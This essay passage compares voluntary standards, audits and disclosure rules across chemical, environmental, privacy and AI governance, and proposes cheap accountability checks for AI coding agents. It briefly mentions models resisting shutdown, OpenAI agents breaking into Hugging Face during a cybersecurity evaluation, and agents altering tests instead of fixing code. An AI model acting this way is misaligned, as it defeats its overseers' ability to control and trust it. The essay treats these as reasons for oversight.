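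The replacement drops the stronger duties that consumer and labour groups had defended: the general duty of care, the risk-management programmes and the impact assessments. It keeps notices, explanations for people who receive an unfavourable decision, and a chance to correct wrong data and ask for human review. This is more than a bare disclosure rule, because a person who has just lost a job or a loan gets an explanation when they have a reason to read it. Fung, Graham and Weil would probably prefer that to a table on a careers page. But the replacement leaves more of the work of finding discrimination to the people who suffer it.

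The European Union has so far mainly postponed the duties it places on AI providers. Its AI Act classes hiring tools as high-risk and requires their providers to manage risks, keep technical records and design for human oversight. These duties were due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay, partly because the technical standards companies needed weren't ready. In May 2026 negotiators agreed to postpone the duties until December 2027 for hiring tools and similar systems, and until August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Large companies had asked for a pause, while more than a hundred civil society groups had attacked the wider package of changes as a rollback of people's rights. The core duties remain in the text, but each delay gives companies another chance to argue against them.

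California's SB 1047, which passed the legislature in 2024, would have required developers of the most expensive AI models to be able to shut a model down completely, take reasonable care against catastrophic harm, and hire an outside auditor every year. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September, arguing that it targeted models by size and cost rather than by how risky their use was, and that it could give the public a false sense of security.

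A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. Large developers must publish a safety framework, release a report with each new frontier model and tell the state about critical safety incidents. The law also protects employees who report serious dangers. It has no shutdown requirement or general duty of care, and the legislature removed a plan for outside audits before the final vote. Anthropic endorsed the bill, but some industry groups still opposed it.

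The smaller set of duties was partly a concession to the companies, but it also followed some expert advice. A group of experts convened by Newsom had recommended more transparency, arguing that the state knew too little about what developers were doing. The group also recommended outside verification, which SB 53 doesn't require.

Unlike Local Law 144, SB 53 makes a developer's public promises legally binding. A developer that fails to follow its own published framework can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. This gives developers a reason to keep their promises, but also to make them modest or vague.

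## Voluntary standards and commitments among companies

California can fine a large AI developer for breaking its own published promises, but no such law covers most promises by AI companies. These promises are closer to voluntary standards, which are published practices that companies can choose to sign up to or follow. Other industries have used such standards for decades. Some of the best evidence on whether they work comes from pollution data, because American law requires large factories to report their toxic emissions whether or not they have signed up to a standard.

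### Why companies join

An accident at one company can damage a whole industry's reputation. In the 1980s Americans turned against chemical companies, partly because of a leak at Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal, India, that killed thousands of people. King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, report that favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. Polls showed that most people didn't distinguish one chemical company from another, so no company could restore its reputation alone. Jennifer Nash, who compared the environmental codes of American trade associations, found that the codes emerged in industries that the public and the government saw as unsafe, untrustworthy or lacking self-control.

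Companies that share a reputation also have an incentive to leave the work to others. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, points out that the whole industry is often harmed when self-regulation fails. Similarly, a company that does nothing can benefit when its competitors improve. To attract members, a standard has to offer a benefit that outsiders can't get.

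Companies often gain a good reputation from adopting a voluntary standard. In *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance*, Potoski and Prakash (2005) studied ISO 14001, an international standard for how an organisation manages its effects on the environment. Setting up and auditing the required system cost between $25,000 and more than $100,000 per facility. In return, a facility could advertise its certificate. One manager flew an ISO 14001 flag outside the plant, and an official in Wisconsin called the standard the "gold standard" of its kind. Managers disagreed about whether ordinary consumers noticed.

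Business customers can push companies to adopt voluntary standards. Ford required its suppliers to get certified to ISO 14001, the environmental management standard, so certification was effectively mandatory for companies that depended on Ford's business. *Is there evidence for export-led adoption of ISO 14001?* (2021), a review of 20 years of studies, found that exporting encourages companies to adopt the standard, even after correcting for journals' preference for positive results.

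Fear of the law can also lead companies to adopt voluntary standards. In a study of about 59,000 Mexican facilities, Blackman and Guerrero (2012) found that a fine from environmental regulators roughly doubled a facility's likelihood of getting certified over the next three years.

A company in trouble has the most to learn from other members and may join a voluntary standard because it intends to improve, but it may only want protection from scrutiny and blame. King and Lenox describe how a standard can act as a "smoke screen" by making good and bad companies look alike. After an accident, a member can argue that it wasn't negligent because it followed the industry's accepted practice. This protection works only while outsiders can't tell what members do, and it gives the dirtiest companies the strongest reason to join.

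### Responsible Care and self-assessment

The American chemical industry's trade association launched Responsible Care in 1989 and made it a condition of membership. The programme had ten principles and more than 100 management practices on areas such as emergency planning, waste and transport, but it set no targets for results. For example, a company had to work on reducing its waste but could choose by how much, so in principle it could comply by using less paper in its offices.

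A board member described the association's approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Members assessed their own progress every year and sent in a report signed by the chief executive. Nobody outside had to check it. The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the programme, but had never done so.

King and Lenox compared members with other chemical companies from 1987 to 1996, using data on 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 firms. To make emissions of different chemicals comparable, they weighted each chemical by how small a spill would trigger an emergency report. A pound of a chemical with a one-pound threshold therefore counted as much as 5,000 pounds of one with a 5,000-pound threshold. They then compared each facility's total with the total expected for a facility of its size in the same part of the industry.

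Large, well-known companies that specialised in chemicals joined more often, as we would expect if they had the most reputation to protect. So did companies that polluted more than their peers.

Members then improved more slowly than non-members. This difference was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for permanent differences between companies, but that test relied only on companies that joined or left during the period. Their results give no sign that membership sped up improvement, but don't clearly show that it slowed improvement either. The industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period. King and Lenox suggest that Responsible Care may even have helped non-members more than members, by drawing outsiders' attention to the companies that hadn't joined.

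Using more years of data, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) later found a worse result in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*. They followed 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001 and estimated that participation in Responsible Care raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with similar plants outside the programme. They tried to separate the programme's effect from the kind of company that joins it, partly by using membership of the trade association before Responsible Care existed.

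Members may have done better on accidents. Over the same years, participation prevented an estimated 0.66 to 2.99 accidents per 100 plants each year, depending on the method. This would make sense if companies mostly carried out the parts of the programme that served their own interests, because an explosion costs the plant's owner much more than routine emissions do.

### ISO 14001 and outside auditors

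ISO 14001 also sets requirements for management rather than results. A facility has to review its environmental practices, assign responsibilities and plan how to correct problems, but it doesn't have to meet any particular limit on pollution. The main difference from early Responsible Care is that an outside auditor usually checks the system before certifying the facility, and returns every year. A company can declare its own compliance, but the standard's publisher encourages outside certification.

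Potoski and Prakash examined 3,709 American facilities regulated under the Clean Air Act, 151 of which were certified by the end of 2001. They measured how many months each facility spent in violation of air pollution rules in 2000 and 2001. Because certified facilities might already have differed from the others, they first predicted which facilities would get certified, using factors such as size, inspections and past violations, and then estimated the effect of certification after adjusting for that prediction. Certification reduced the time a facility spent in violation by about 25 days a year.

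This result depends heavily on the adjustment. Certified facilities spent 11.4% of the time in violation and the others 12.5%, a difference of about four days a year. Even that gap is uncertain, because the study's summary statistics also give 11.4% as the average for all facilities. Since 96% of them had no certificate, the overall average should be close to 12.5%. Most of the 25 days comes from the model's estimate that certified facilities would have done worse than average without certification. That could be true, since facilities with a middling record were the most likely to join, but the simple averages aren't enough to confirm it.

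Later studies of ISO 14001 disagree:

- In Mexico, Blackman (2012), in *Does Eco-Certification Boost Regulatory Compliance in Developing Countries?*, used data on more than 80,000 facilities. Recently fined plants were more likely to get certified, and regulators then fined them just as often as similar plants without a certificate.
- *The impact of ISO 14001 on corporate environmental performance* followed 116 Swedish manufacturers over 12 years, and its researchers found no statistically significant differences between certified and uncertified firms.
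- Erauskin-Tolosa, Zubeltzu-Jaka and colleagues (2020), in *ISO 14001, EMAS and environmental performance*, combined 53 studies of ISO 14001 and a similar European scheme and found a positive effect overall. It was stronger among companies that had held their certificates for longer.
- *Greener standards, cleaner production?* (2025) links wider adoption to lower energy intensity and greenhouse gas emissions.

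ISO 14001 probably helps a little on average, but an outsider can learn little about a particular factory from its certificate. Companies that stay certified for years may have been better managed to begin with, which is difficult to correct for.

### What audits and expulsion add

Potoski and Prakash suspected, but did not test, that ISO 14001 did better because of its auditors. The managers and regulators they interviewed repeatedly said that outside audits discouraged companies from shirking. However, the two programmes also differed in other ways, and the studies measured different outcomes. One measured pollution and the other measured rule-breaking, and a plant can pollute more without breaking a rule.

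Responsible Care later added audits, which made it a better test. From 2005, members had to get outside certification of their headquarters and facilities. They also had to report performance data, which the association posted on its website, according to Quality Digest, a trade magazine. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared members with other chemical plants before and after the change, using 821 plants from 1996 to 2010, and found no detectable average effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 facilities.

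These results are strong evidence against the idea that any voluntary programme works once someone audits it. One explanation is that the auditors checked whether a company had the right management system, which a company can have without polluting less. Bromley and Powell described this gap between means and ends. Another explanation is that an audit changes little unless failing it has consequences for the company.

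Audits and expulsion depend on each other, as a variation on the earlier inequality shows. Suppose a programme costs a company $100,000 a year more than it saves, and membership is worth $500,000 a year to the company. The company will carry out the programme if the chance of being caught skipping it, multiplied by what the company would then lose, exceeds $100,000.

| Programme (invented figures) | Chance of getting caught | Loss if caught | Expected loss | Does the company do the work? |
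| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Self-assessment only | 1% | $0 | $0 | No |
| Outside audit, no expulsion | 50% | $0 | $0 | No |
| Expulsion, no audit | 1% | $500,000 | $5,000 | No |
| Outside audit and expulsion | 50% | $500,000 | $250,000 | Yes |

An audit still has some value without expulsion, because it can embarrass managers or show them a problem they had missed. Such an audit probably matters most when a company breaks rules out of ignorance.

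Trade associations rarely want to expel members. Antitrust law limits how far competitors can punish each other, and the association exists to serve its members. King and Lenox add that an association can protect its members by improving the industry's image without fixing the underlying problem. They contrast Responsible Care with the American nuclear industry's self-regulation, which was backed by a government regulator. The nuclear industry's institute twice passed its assessment of a member to the regulator, which in one case ordered a shutdown.

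King takes a similar view of self-regulation in general. He writes in the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that effective programmes use pressure from campaign groups or the threat of regulation to discipline members, and that the more successful ones often have third parties check compliance.

Responsible Care still exists, and nearly 1,200 facilities undergo outside audits, according to the American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers 2024* (2024). Members have cut sulphur oxide emissions by 45% since 2017. Their emissions of hazardous air pollutants have risen by 2% over the same period, with 14% more facilities reporting them. The council doesn't compare these figures with those of non-members, so they can't show what the programme achieved.

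### Three privacy signals on the web

The histories of three technical privacy standards tried on the web show that a standard's results depend heavily on whether anyone can check a promise and punish a false one.

**P3P**, which the web's main standards body approved in 2002, let a website publish its privacy policy in a form that browsers could read. Microsoft's Internet Explorer used a short version of the policy to decide whether to block certain cookies, the small files that sites use to recognise visitors. This gave sites a reason to publish a policy that the browser would accept, but the browser couldn't check whether the policy was true. In *Token Attempt* (2010), Pedro Leon, Lorrie Cranor and colleagues collected these short policies from 33,139 websites and found errors in 11,176, or about a third. Thousands of sites had copied the same invalid policy, which people had recommended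 as a way to stop the browser blocking cookies. Internet Explorer's default settings left cookies unblocked for 98% of the invalid policies. Some of the sites held a privacy seal from TRUSTe, a certification company.

Do Not Track was a browser setting that sent each site a request not to track the user. The site decided how to respond. Major browsers began adding the setting in 2011, but advertisers, browser makers and privacy groups couldn't agree on what counted as tracking. When Microsoft turned the signal on by default, advertisers argued that it no longer expressed a user's choice. California passed a law in 2013 that required sites to say how they responded to the signal, but didn't require them to obey it. Most sites ignored the signal. The standards group closed in 2019 without an agreed standard, and Firefox removed the setting in 2025.

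**Global Privacy Control**, launched in 2020, sends a similar but narrower signal, a request that a site not sell or share the user's personal data. California treats the request as legally valid, and Colorado and several other states have since required companies to honour signals of this kind. In 2022 the cosmetics retailer Sephora paid $1.2 million to settle California's claims against it, including that it ignored the signal. In September 2025, regulators in California, Colorado and Connecticut announced a joint investigation of businesses that still appeared to be ignoring it.

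| Signal | What a site promises | Who can check | Penalty for ignoring or misusing it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| P3P | That its own policy is accurate | Almost nobody | Very unlikely |
| Do Not Track | Nothing, unless it chooses to | Outsiders, in part | None in most cases |
| Global Privacy Control | To stop selling or sharing data where the law requires it | Regulators, in part | Fines in some states |

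A regulator can visit a site with Global Privacy Control turned on and check whether advertisers still receive data. This makes a breach easier to detect than a false P3P policy, though the regulator can't see data the site shares in less visible ways. The law also defined the signal, which companies hadn't managed to do for Do Not Track, so the threat of fines probably isn't the only reason Global Privacy Control has done better.

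### The White House commitments of 2023

Seven AI companies agreed to eight commitments at the White House in July 2023, the first major set of joint promises AI companies had made to a government. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The companies promised, among other things, to test their models for dangerous abilities, share information about risks, and protect their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model without the company's safeguards.

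Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored all 16 companies on the evidence they had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers separately scored each company on each indicator, agreed on 75.6% of the 480 scores, and settled the rest in discussion with their colleagues.

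The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, or 25 of the 30 indicators, and Apple came last with 13%. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for developers of advanced AI, averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other companies.

Companies did worst on model-weight security, with an average of 17%. (The results section gives 22.9%, but that can't be right. Eleven companies scored zero on the three indicators and none scored full marks, so the average could be at most about 21%. The 17% in the abstract fits the scores described.)

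These scores are based only on published evidence, so a low score might reflect secrecy rather than inaction. Apart from one commitment on public reporting, the companies never promised to publish what they did, and they have good reasons to keep quiet about how they protect their model weights. High scores can also mislead. The highest average, 92% for labelling AI-generated audio and images, is partly due to companies that had no models that generate audio or images and so received full marks automatically. The eight companies with such models averaged 84%.

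Some commitments were too vague to score reliably. The companies promised to work on "protecting children" without saying how. Wang and colleagues credited any constructive step that met a minimum standard, even if the company also did things that worked against the commitment. Meta therefore received the point for its work with child protection organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some child abuse.

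The study also can't show whether the commitments changed anything, because many companies might have taken the same steps without them. King and Lenox could compare Responsible Care members with nonmembers because the law required both groups to report their emissions. Nobody collects comparable data on AI companies. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments be more specific, and that companies later publish a report, for example after six months, on what they did about each one.

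### What agent developers publish

Information about the safety of AI agents is even scarcer than information about the models they run on. In the index of 30 agents by Staufer and colleagues, more than half of the safety entries had no public information. This share was highest among agents for business workflows (66%) and lowest among chat-based agents (44%). Claude Code was the only agent with information on all eight safety topics, while the agents from Manus and Moonshot AI had information on only one.

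The developers of half of the 30 agents referred to some AI safety framework, but only four agents had a published safety evaluation of the agent itself: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. Evaluating the agent itself matters because its risks depend on its tools, memory and permissions as well as on its model. A model that is safe in a chat window may not be safe with access to a company's customer records.

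Companies can also easily shift responsibility for testing to one another. Most of the developers build on a model from Anthropic, Google or OpenAI, and many let customers design their own agents. Developers can't foresee every use of these agents, and the customers who design them can't inspect the underlying model. HubSpot, for example, had a security firm test its agents but published neither the methods nor the results.

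The problem seen with Do Not Track has recurred in how agents treat websites. Six of the 30 agents identified themselves in a way that resembles an ordinary Chrome browser, so a site owner may not recognise them as agents and so be unable to apply the site's rules to them. Only ChatGPT Agent signed its requests cryptographically, which lets a site confirm where they came from.

The index is current to the end of 2025, and developers may have published more since. Staufer and colleagues gave the companies four weeks to correct their entries, but only four companies responded with substantive comments.

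### The EU code and ISO 42001

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, gives companies a voluntary way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signing it should reduce their paperwork and legal uncertainty. Companies that don't sign must still comply with the Act and show it in some other way. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

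Most of the large Western developers signed the code within weeks, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Google signed despite warning that the rules could slow AI in Europe. Meta refused, saying that the code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the AI Act. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, objecting that the rest would harm innovation and that the copyright rules went too far. The large Chinese developers weren't among the early signatories.

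This pattern roughly fits the research on ISO 14001, because fear of the regulator makes a voluntary standard attractive. But we can infer little about a company's safety practices from its signature. Meta must still comply with the AI Act despite refusing to sign, and a company may sign mainly to have an easier time with the Commission.

ISO 42001, published in December 2023, is the closest AI equivalent of ISO 14001. An organisation sets up a system for managing AI risks, and an outside auditor can certify it. Amazon's cloud business announced its certification in November 2024, and Anthropic announced its own in January 2025. Staufer and colleagues found that general business standards were more widely adopted than AI safety frameworks, but they counted ISO 42001 together with older security standards. Neither their finding nor these announcements show how common ISO 42001 is. A certificate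 can reassure a corporate customer that someone is in charge of AI risk, but it doesn't show that a particular agent is safe. The mixed results for ISO 14001 are also a reason not to expect too much from ISO 42001.

### How labs have changed their own frameworks

The leading AI labs also write standards for themselves. A safety framework lists the dangerous abilities that a company will test for, such as helping to make biological weapons, and the safeguards it will require if a model has those abilities. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish such frameworks.

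Several companies have since loosened their commitments. In April 2025 OpenAI added a provision that it might reduce its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, though it would first confirm that the risks had changed and would announce the decision publicly. The same revision removed persuasion from the risks its framework tracks. Anthropic had promised in 2023 to pause development if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. In February 2026 it dropped the promise to pause regardless of what competitors did, arguing that pausing while others continued might not make the world safer.

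Other changes made the frameworks stricter. Google DeepMind extended its framework in September 2025 to cover harmful manipulation and models that might resist attempts to shut them down. Anthropic turned on stronger protections for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 because it couldn't rule out that the model would help someone make a weapon, though it had narrowed its security standard shortly before. Anthropic's 2026 revision weakened its promise to pause but also introduced regular public risk reports, with outside review in some cases.

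OpenAI and Anthropic both pointed to competitors, which is the problem Lenox described. A company that slows down bears the whole burden, while everyone shares the benefit. If it expects others to continue anyway, its promise starts to look damaging to the company and pointless. A promise that depends on what competitors do is therefore more believable, but it offers the least protection when competition is most intense.

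Loosening a framework can also narrow the gap between policy and practice without making anything safer. If a company was never going to pause, deleting its promise to pause makes its policy more accurate. The public loses a standard to hold the company to, although only the company could decide whether to apply it.

### The White House accord of 2026

On 29 September 2026, AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. The accord is a new set of voluntary commitments. The administration uses "Super Intelligence" for all AI, according to *What's In A Name?* (2026) by the law firm Arnold & Porter.

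*Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 2026) reported on 3 December that, under the accord, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

Outside auditors are a clear improvement on the 2023 commitments, which included no way to check whether companies kept them. But on this timetable companies will hire auditors a month before the minimum standards are due, so the auditors may start work before anyone has decided what they should check. Responsible Care's experience suggests that this decision will matter a great deal. An auditor who confirms that a safety team exists will learn much less than one who examines whether the team can delay a release. The value of the audits also depends on whether the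 auditors publish their findings, whether they are independent of the companies that pay them, and what a company loses if it fails an audit.

The accord came about two months after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026. OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot". Evidence is lacking that it led to the accord in the way that Bhopal helped lead to Responsible Care. The timing is consistent with such a link, but also with other explanations. By mid-September, for example, leaders of several AI companies had already publicly supported slowing down AI development, according to the Associated Press. Showing that the break-in made a difference would require drafts of the accord from before and after July, or accounts from the people who negotiated it.

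## Checks that do not depend on self-report

The companies that signed the White House accord are supposed to hire the auditors who will examine them. Disclosure statements and sign-offs have a related weakness, because the person whose conduct is in question supplies nearly all the evidence. Some ways of getting evidence from other sources take less work than the forms that projects and journals already use.

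### A four-part test

A safeguard can cost little and still hold someone responsible if it meets four conditions:

1. A named person answers for the result.
2. A record exists that this person did not write.
3. Checking the record is cheap.
4. A failure has consequences for the named person.

In the earlier inequality, the second and third conditions raise p, the chance that someone notices a breach, while adding little to c, the effort of complying. The first and fourth make F, the loss from getting caught, larger than zero. Because the inequality multiplies p by F, missing one condition can cancel out the others. For example, a Linux sign-off puts a contributor's name in a public history, but nobody else records whether the contributor read the code. A complete log of an agent's actions can reveal a breach, but if the log leads back to an anonymous account, there may be nobody to hold responsible.

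Nobody has tested the four conditions together. The best support for them comes from two large field experiments, one on tax returns in Denmark and one on factory pollution in India.

### Income that someone else reports

Danish employers and banks report most people's wages and interest directly to the tax authority. People report the rest of their income themselves, such as earnings from self-employment. *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?* (Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues, 2011) studied how much of each kind of income people hid. The tax authority thoroughly audited a randomly chosen half of a representative sample of more than 40,000 taxpayers.

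The working-paper version of *Unwilling or unable to cheat?* puts the evasion rate at 0.3% for income that third parties reported and 37% for income that people reported themselves. Third parties reported 95% of all income, so these rates imply that the self-reported 5% accounted for nearly 90% of the evasion.

That comparison wasn't randomised. Self-employed people may differ from wage earners, and auditors can miss cash that left no trace. But a gap of more than a hundredfold is hard to explain by differences in honesty. The randomised parts of the experiment also suggest that the chance of detection affects reporting. People the authority had audited self-reported more income the next year, as did people who received a letter threatening an audit, especially if the letter stated a higher chance of one.

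The maker of a coding agent could do what the employer does, since its software already handles every command the agent runs. But an employer reports an amount of money that it has to record anyway, while no company's software records whether a programmer understood a change. Another difference is that the agent's maker might prefer a record that makes its product look good.

### Auditors who were checked themselves

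The Indian state of Gujarat has required its more polluting plants to get outside audits since 1996. An auditor measures pollution at the plant three times a year and sends the results to the regulator, which can withdraw a dishonest auditor's certificate. But each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind, would have cost about 40,000, so some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

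Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to try a different arrangement. They took 473 plants and randomly assigned about half of them to new rules for two years:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditor's readings, unannounced and usually within a couple of weeks.
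- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the engineers', and ranged from 35,000 to 52,500 rupees.

The researchers also had engineers re-measure pollution at some of the plants under the old rules. Auditors had reported that 93% of these plants were within the legal limit for airborne particles, but the engineers found that 59% exceeded it. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell just under the limit, compared with 19% of the engineers'. Auditors seem to have invented figures that would pass without attracting attention.

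Across all pollutants, auditors under the old rules falsely reported compliance for about 29% of readings. The new rules reduced this by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time and reported more honestly under the new ones, so the improvement didn't come from switching to more honest firms.

Plants under the new rules also polluted less, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. Capping the most extreme readings lowers the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14. Nearly all the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. Duflo and colleagues attribute this to the regulator reserving its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit. In the year before the experiment, the authorities had imposed such a penalty on about one plant in ten by cutting off its utilities.

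The experiment tested all the changes together, so it can't show which mattered most. Reported pollution jumped when accuracy pay began, which suggests that the pay had its own effect, but every auditor under the new rules started receiving it at the same time. The new rules also did nothing about plants that filed no audit, a gap that New York's hiring law shares. About 30% of plants didn't file in a typical year, with no clear difference between the two groups.

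These audits reduced pollution when Responsible Care's apparently didn't, perhaps because the auditors in Gujarat measured pollution itself instead of examining management systems, and because somebody checked their work.

The AI companies' plan to hire their own auditors resembles Gujarat's old rules. The companies could instead pay into a common fund, accept auditors that someone else assigns, and let a second team repeat a random share of the tests. This would be harder to arrange than in Gujarat, which had 42 audit firms to choose from in the experiment's first year, because few organisations can evaluate a leading AI model and each would need access to trade secrets. Some claims are also harder to re-check than others. A second team can rerun an agent on the same tasks, much as the engineers repeated a pollution reading, but it has no similar way to measure whether a safety team is free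 to delay a release.

Advance warning is another problem. Plants in both groups knew when their auditor was coming and could run their pollution controls that day. A developer that knows which tests an auditor will use can similarly prepare for them.

### Records that the tool writes

The simplest record an agent's maker can supply is the tool's name and version. Li and colleagues recommend recording these automatically wherever possible, so that people can later investigate problems with a particular tool. Automatic recording also means that contributors don't have to remember to report these details or decide whether to.

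A record showing only that AI took part may not be useful for long. Hora and colleagues cite estimates that close to 30% of GitHub projects, and 76% of new ones, had adopted coding agents by early 2026. As AI use becomes the norm, a reviewer will learn more from a record of what the agent did, such as which tests it ran and whether they passed.

Session logs already contain this information, but some tools, such as Claude Code, store them on the programmer's own computer, where the programmer can edit or delete them. Such a log meets the second condition only if nobody tampers with it. A copy on a server that the programmer doesn't control would be more reliable evidence, but much worse for privacy, because an agent's log can contain passwords, customer data, unfinished ideas and every mistake the programmer made. An employer could also use the log to measure how fast people work or how long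 their breaks are, and programmers who expect this may switch to tools that keep no log.

A cryptographic fingerprint could avoid most of that exposure. When the contributor submits a change, the tool would calculate a short code from the session log and attach the code to the pull request. Altering a single character of the log would produce a different code. The contributor could keep the log private unless someone selected that change for review. This wouldn't stop a determined cheat, who could do part of the work in another session or use a modified tool, but it would stop people from editing the log afterwards.

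Checking a log is quick only for narrow questions. A script can check in seconds whether the tests ran. Finding out whether the programmer supervised the agent carefully could mean reading thousands of lines, and even then the log wouldn't show what the programmer understood.

### Evidence that a reviewer can rerun

A project can also require evidence about the contribution instead of about the person who made it. Li and colleagues propose such standards for quantum software. Contributors would explain what a change is meant to do and supply evidence that others can reproduce. Someone who reports or fixes a bug would include an example that triggers it, and someone who adds a feature would test it against stated requirements. The project's automated systems would run the checks before a maintainer reviewed the contribution. Contributors would also record which AI tools they used and for which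 parts, and would remain responsible for explaining the change and dealing with problems.

These requirements would apply to every contribution, whether or not AI was used. Contributors would not have to decide whether their AI use was "substantial", and meeting the requirements would carry no stigma. If the project runs the tests on its own computers, it also produces the record itself. If the example in a bug report fails to trigger the bug, a maintainer might not have to read the report, which would have helped curl.

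The proposal also fits maintainers' complaints. Li and colleagues grouped written comments from nine maintainers after a 2026 programming event. Four raised human oversight, three raised the burden of review, and only one mentioned disclosure. Nine people are too few to represent the field, and nobody has yet measured whether the standards reduce reviewers' work.

An agent required to pass tests could change the tests instead of fixing the code. For this reason, Li and colleagues want maintainers to approve any change to the checks. Their draft design is for an agent that improves a quantum compiler, which translates programs into operations for a particular machine. The agent can't alter the criteria the project uses to judge its work.

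Tests written in good faith can also miss a fault. Quantum programs work on qubits, the quantum equivalent of bits, and the memory needed to simulate one exactly on an ordinary computer roughly doubles with each added qubit. Developers therefore write small tests. Li and colleagues extracted 13,109 qubit counts from the test code of three major projects. The median was two, and 98.9% were 20 or fewer. But a fault in one simulator, Qiskit Aer, appeared only above 64 qubits, when the program gave wrong answers without an error message. Larger tests can be slow. In one project's trials, a check on a 100-qubit circuit was still running after an hour on a powerful machine.

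When checks require a lot of resources, a project might accept weaker evidence if the contributor states its limits. Otherwise a maintainer has to judge the change by reading it. In Li and colleagues' survey, 79% of respondents checked AI-generated code by hand and 60% used automated checks.

### Human review for actions that can't be undone

An agent may take hundreds of actions in a day, few of which could do lasting damage. A system of risk tiers lets the agent work freely on a separate copy of the files, records reversible changes, and requires a person's review only for the rest, such as sending money or deleting customer data.

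Li and colleagues recommend running agents in isolated environments with only the permissions a task requires, and having a maintainer approve any new dependency (outside code that the project relies on). They also recommend limits on spending and retries that the agent can't change, because quantum hardware costs money each time it runs and an agent that keeps retrying a failed experiment can run up a large bill. Unlike an approval prompt, a spending limit works even when nobody is paying attention.

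Reviewing only irreversible actions can save a lot of time. If 10 of an agent's 500 actions are irreversible, giving each of those ten a full minute takes ten minutes, while glancing at all 500 for three seconds each takes 25. But Yan's experiment showed that fewer prompts don't guarantee better decisions. The remaining prompts need to state the consequence in plain words, and perhaps require more than a click. GitHub, for example, makes people type a repository's name before deleting it.

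An automated action reviewer can decide which tier an action belongs to, but it makes mistakes when it has to guess what the user meant. Fixed rules about particular databases or accounts are more predictable, though an agent may find a route they don't cover. Some actions are also easy to misclassify. Installing a package, for example, looks reversible, but the package can run harmful code immediately.

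It is often better to make the action reversible. If a system keeps deleted files for 30 days, deleting one no longer needs anyone's approval, and a mistake takes a few minutes to undo.

### A two-minute form or a thirty-minute review

Automated tests cannot check compliance with some rules, such as a requirement that contributors understand their code. A project could thoroughly review a few randomly chosen contributions instead of asking every contributor for a statement of compliance.

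Suppose a project receives 1,000 contributions a year. Filling in a two-minute form for each contribution would take about 33 hours in total. Reviewing 50 randomly chosen contributions (5%) for 30 minutes each would take 25 hours.

Now suppose that one person breaks the rule ten times. The chance of catching them at least once is

1 − (1 − q × d)ⁿ

where q is the share of contributions reviewed, d is the chance that a review uncovers a breach, and n is the number of breaches. With perfect reviews, this gives 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%.

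| Procedure (invented figures) | Total hours | Who spends them | Chance of catching ten breaches at least once |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two-minute form for everyone | 33 | Contributors | Close to zero |
| Random 5%, reviews uncover every breach | 25 | Reviewers | 40% |
| Random 5%, reviews uncover 70% of breaches | 25 | Reviewers | 30% |
| Random 10%, reviews uncover every breach | 50 | Reviewers | 65% |

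The form works badly because someone willing to break the rule is usually also willing to tick a box saying they followed it. It still reminds honest people of the rule, so a project could keep a one-line version. A false answer would also be easier to punish than silence.

Random review takes fewer total hours than the form, but it shifts work to maintainers, whose time is scarce in most projects. A review that requires the contributor to explain the change also takes the contributor's time.

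Deterrence also depends on the size of the penalty. In the earlier example, a contributor who disclosed lost 105 units in effort and reputation. At a 5% chance of detection, the penalty must exceed 2,100 units to outweigh that loss. A respected contributor might lose that much if caught, but someone who just opened an account to submit one patch would lose very little. Reviewing more first contributions would help, but it would add another hurdle for newcomers.

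Selecting contributions at random, rather than following up suspicions, avoids favouring reviewers' friends or singling out people whose English sounds unusual. It also lets the project estimate how many people break the rule, which it can't get from disclosure rates. If reviewers find breaches in 5 of the 50 contributions, the best estimate for all 1,000 is 10%, with a plausible range from about 3% to 22%.

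A project doesn't weaken its checks by announcing what share of contributions it will check, as long as nobody can predict which ones. In Gujarat, auditors knew that engineers would repeat 20% of their readings, but not which readings.

### ICML's no-AI rule

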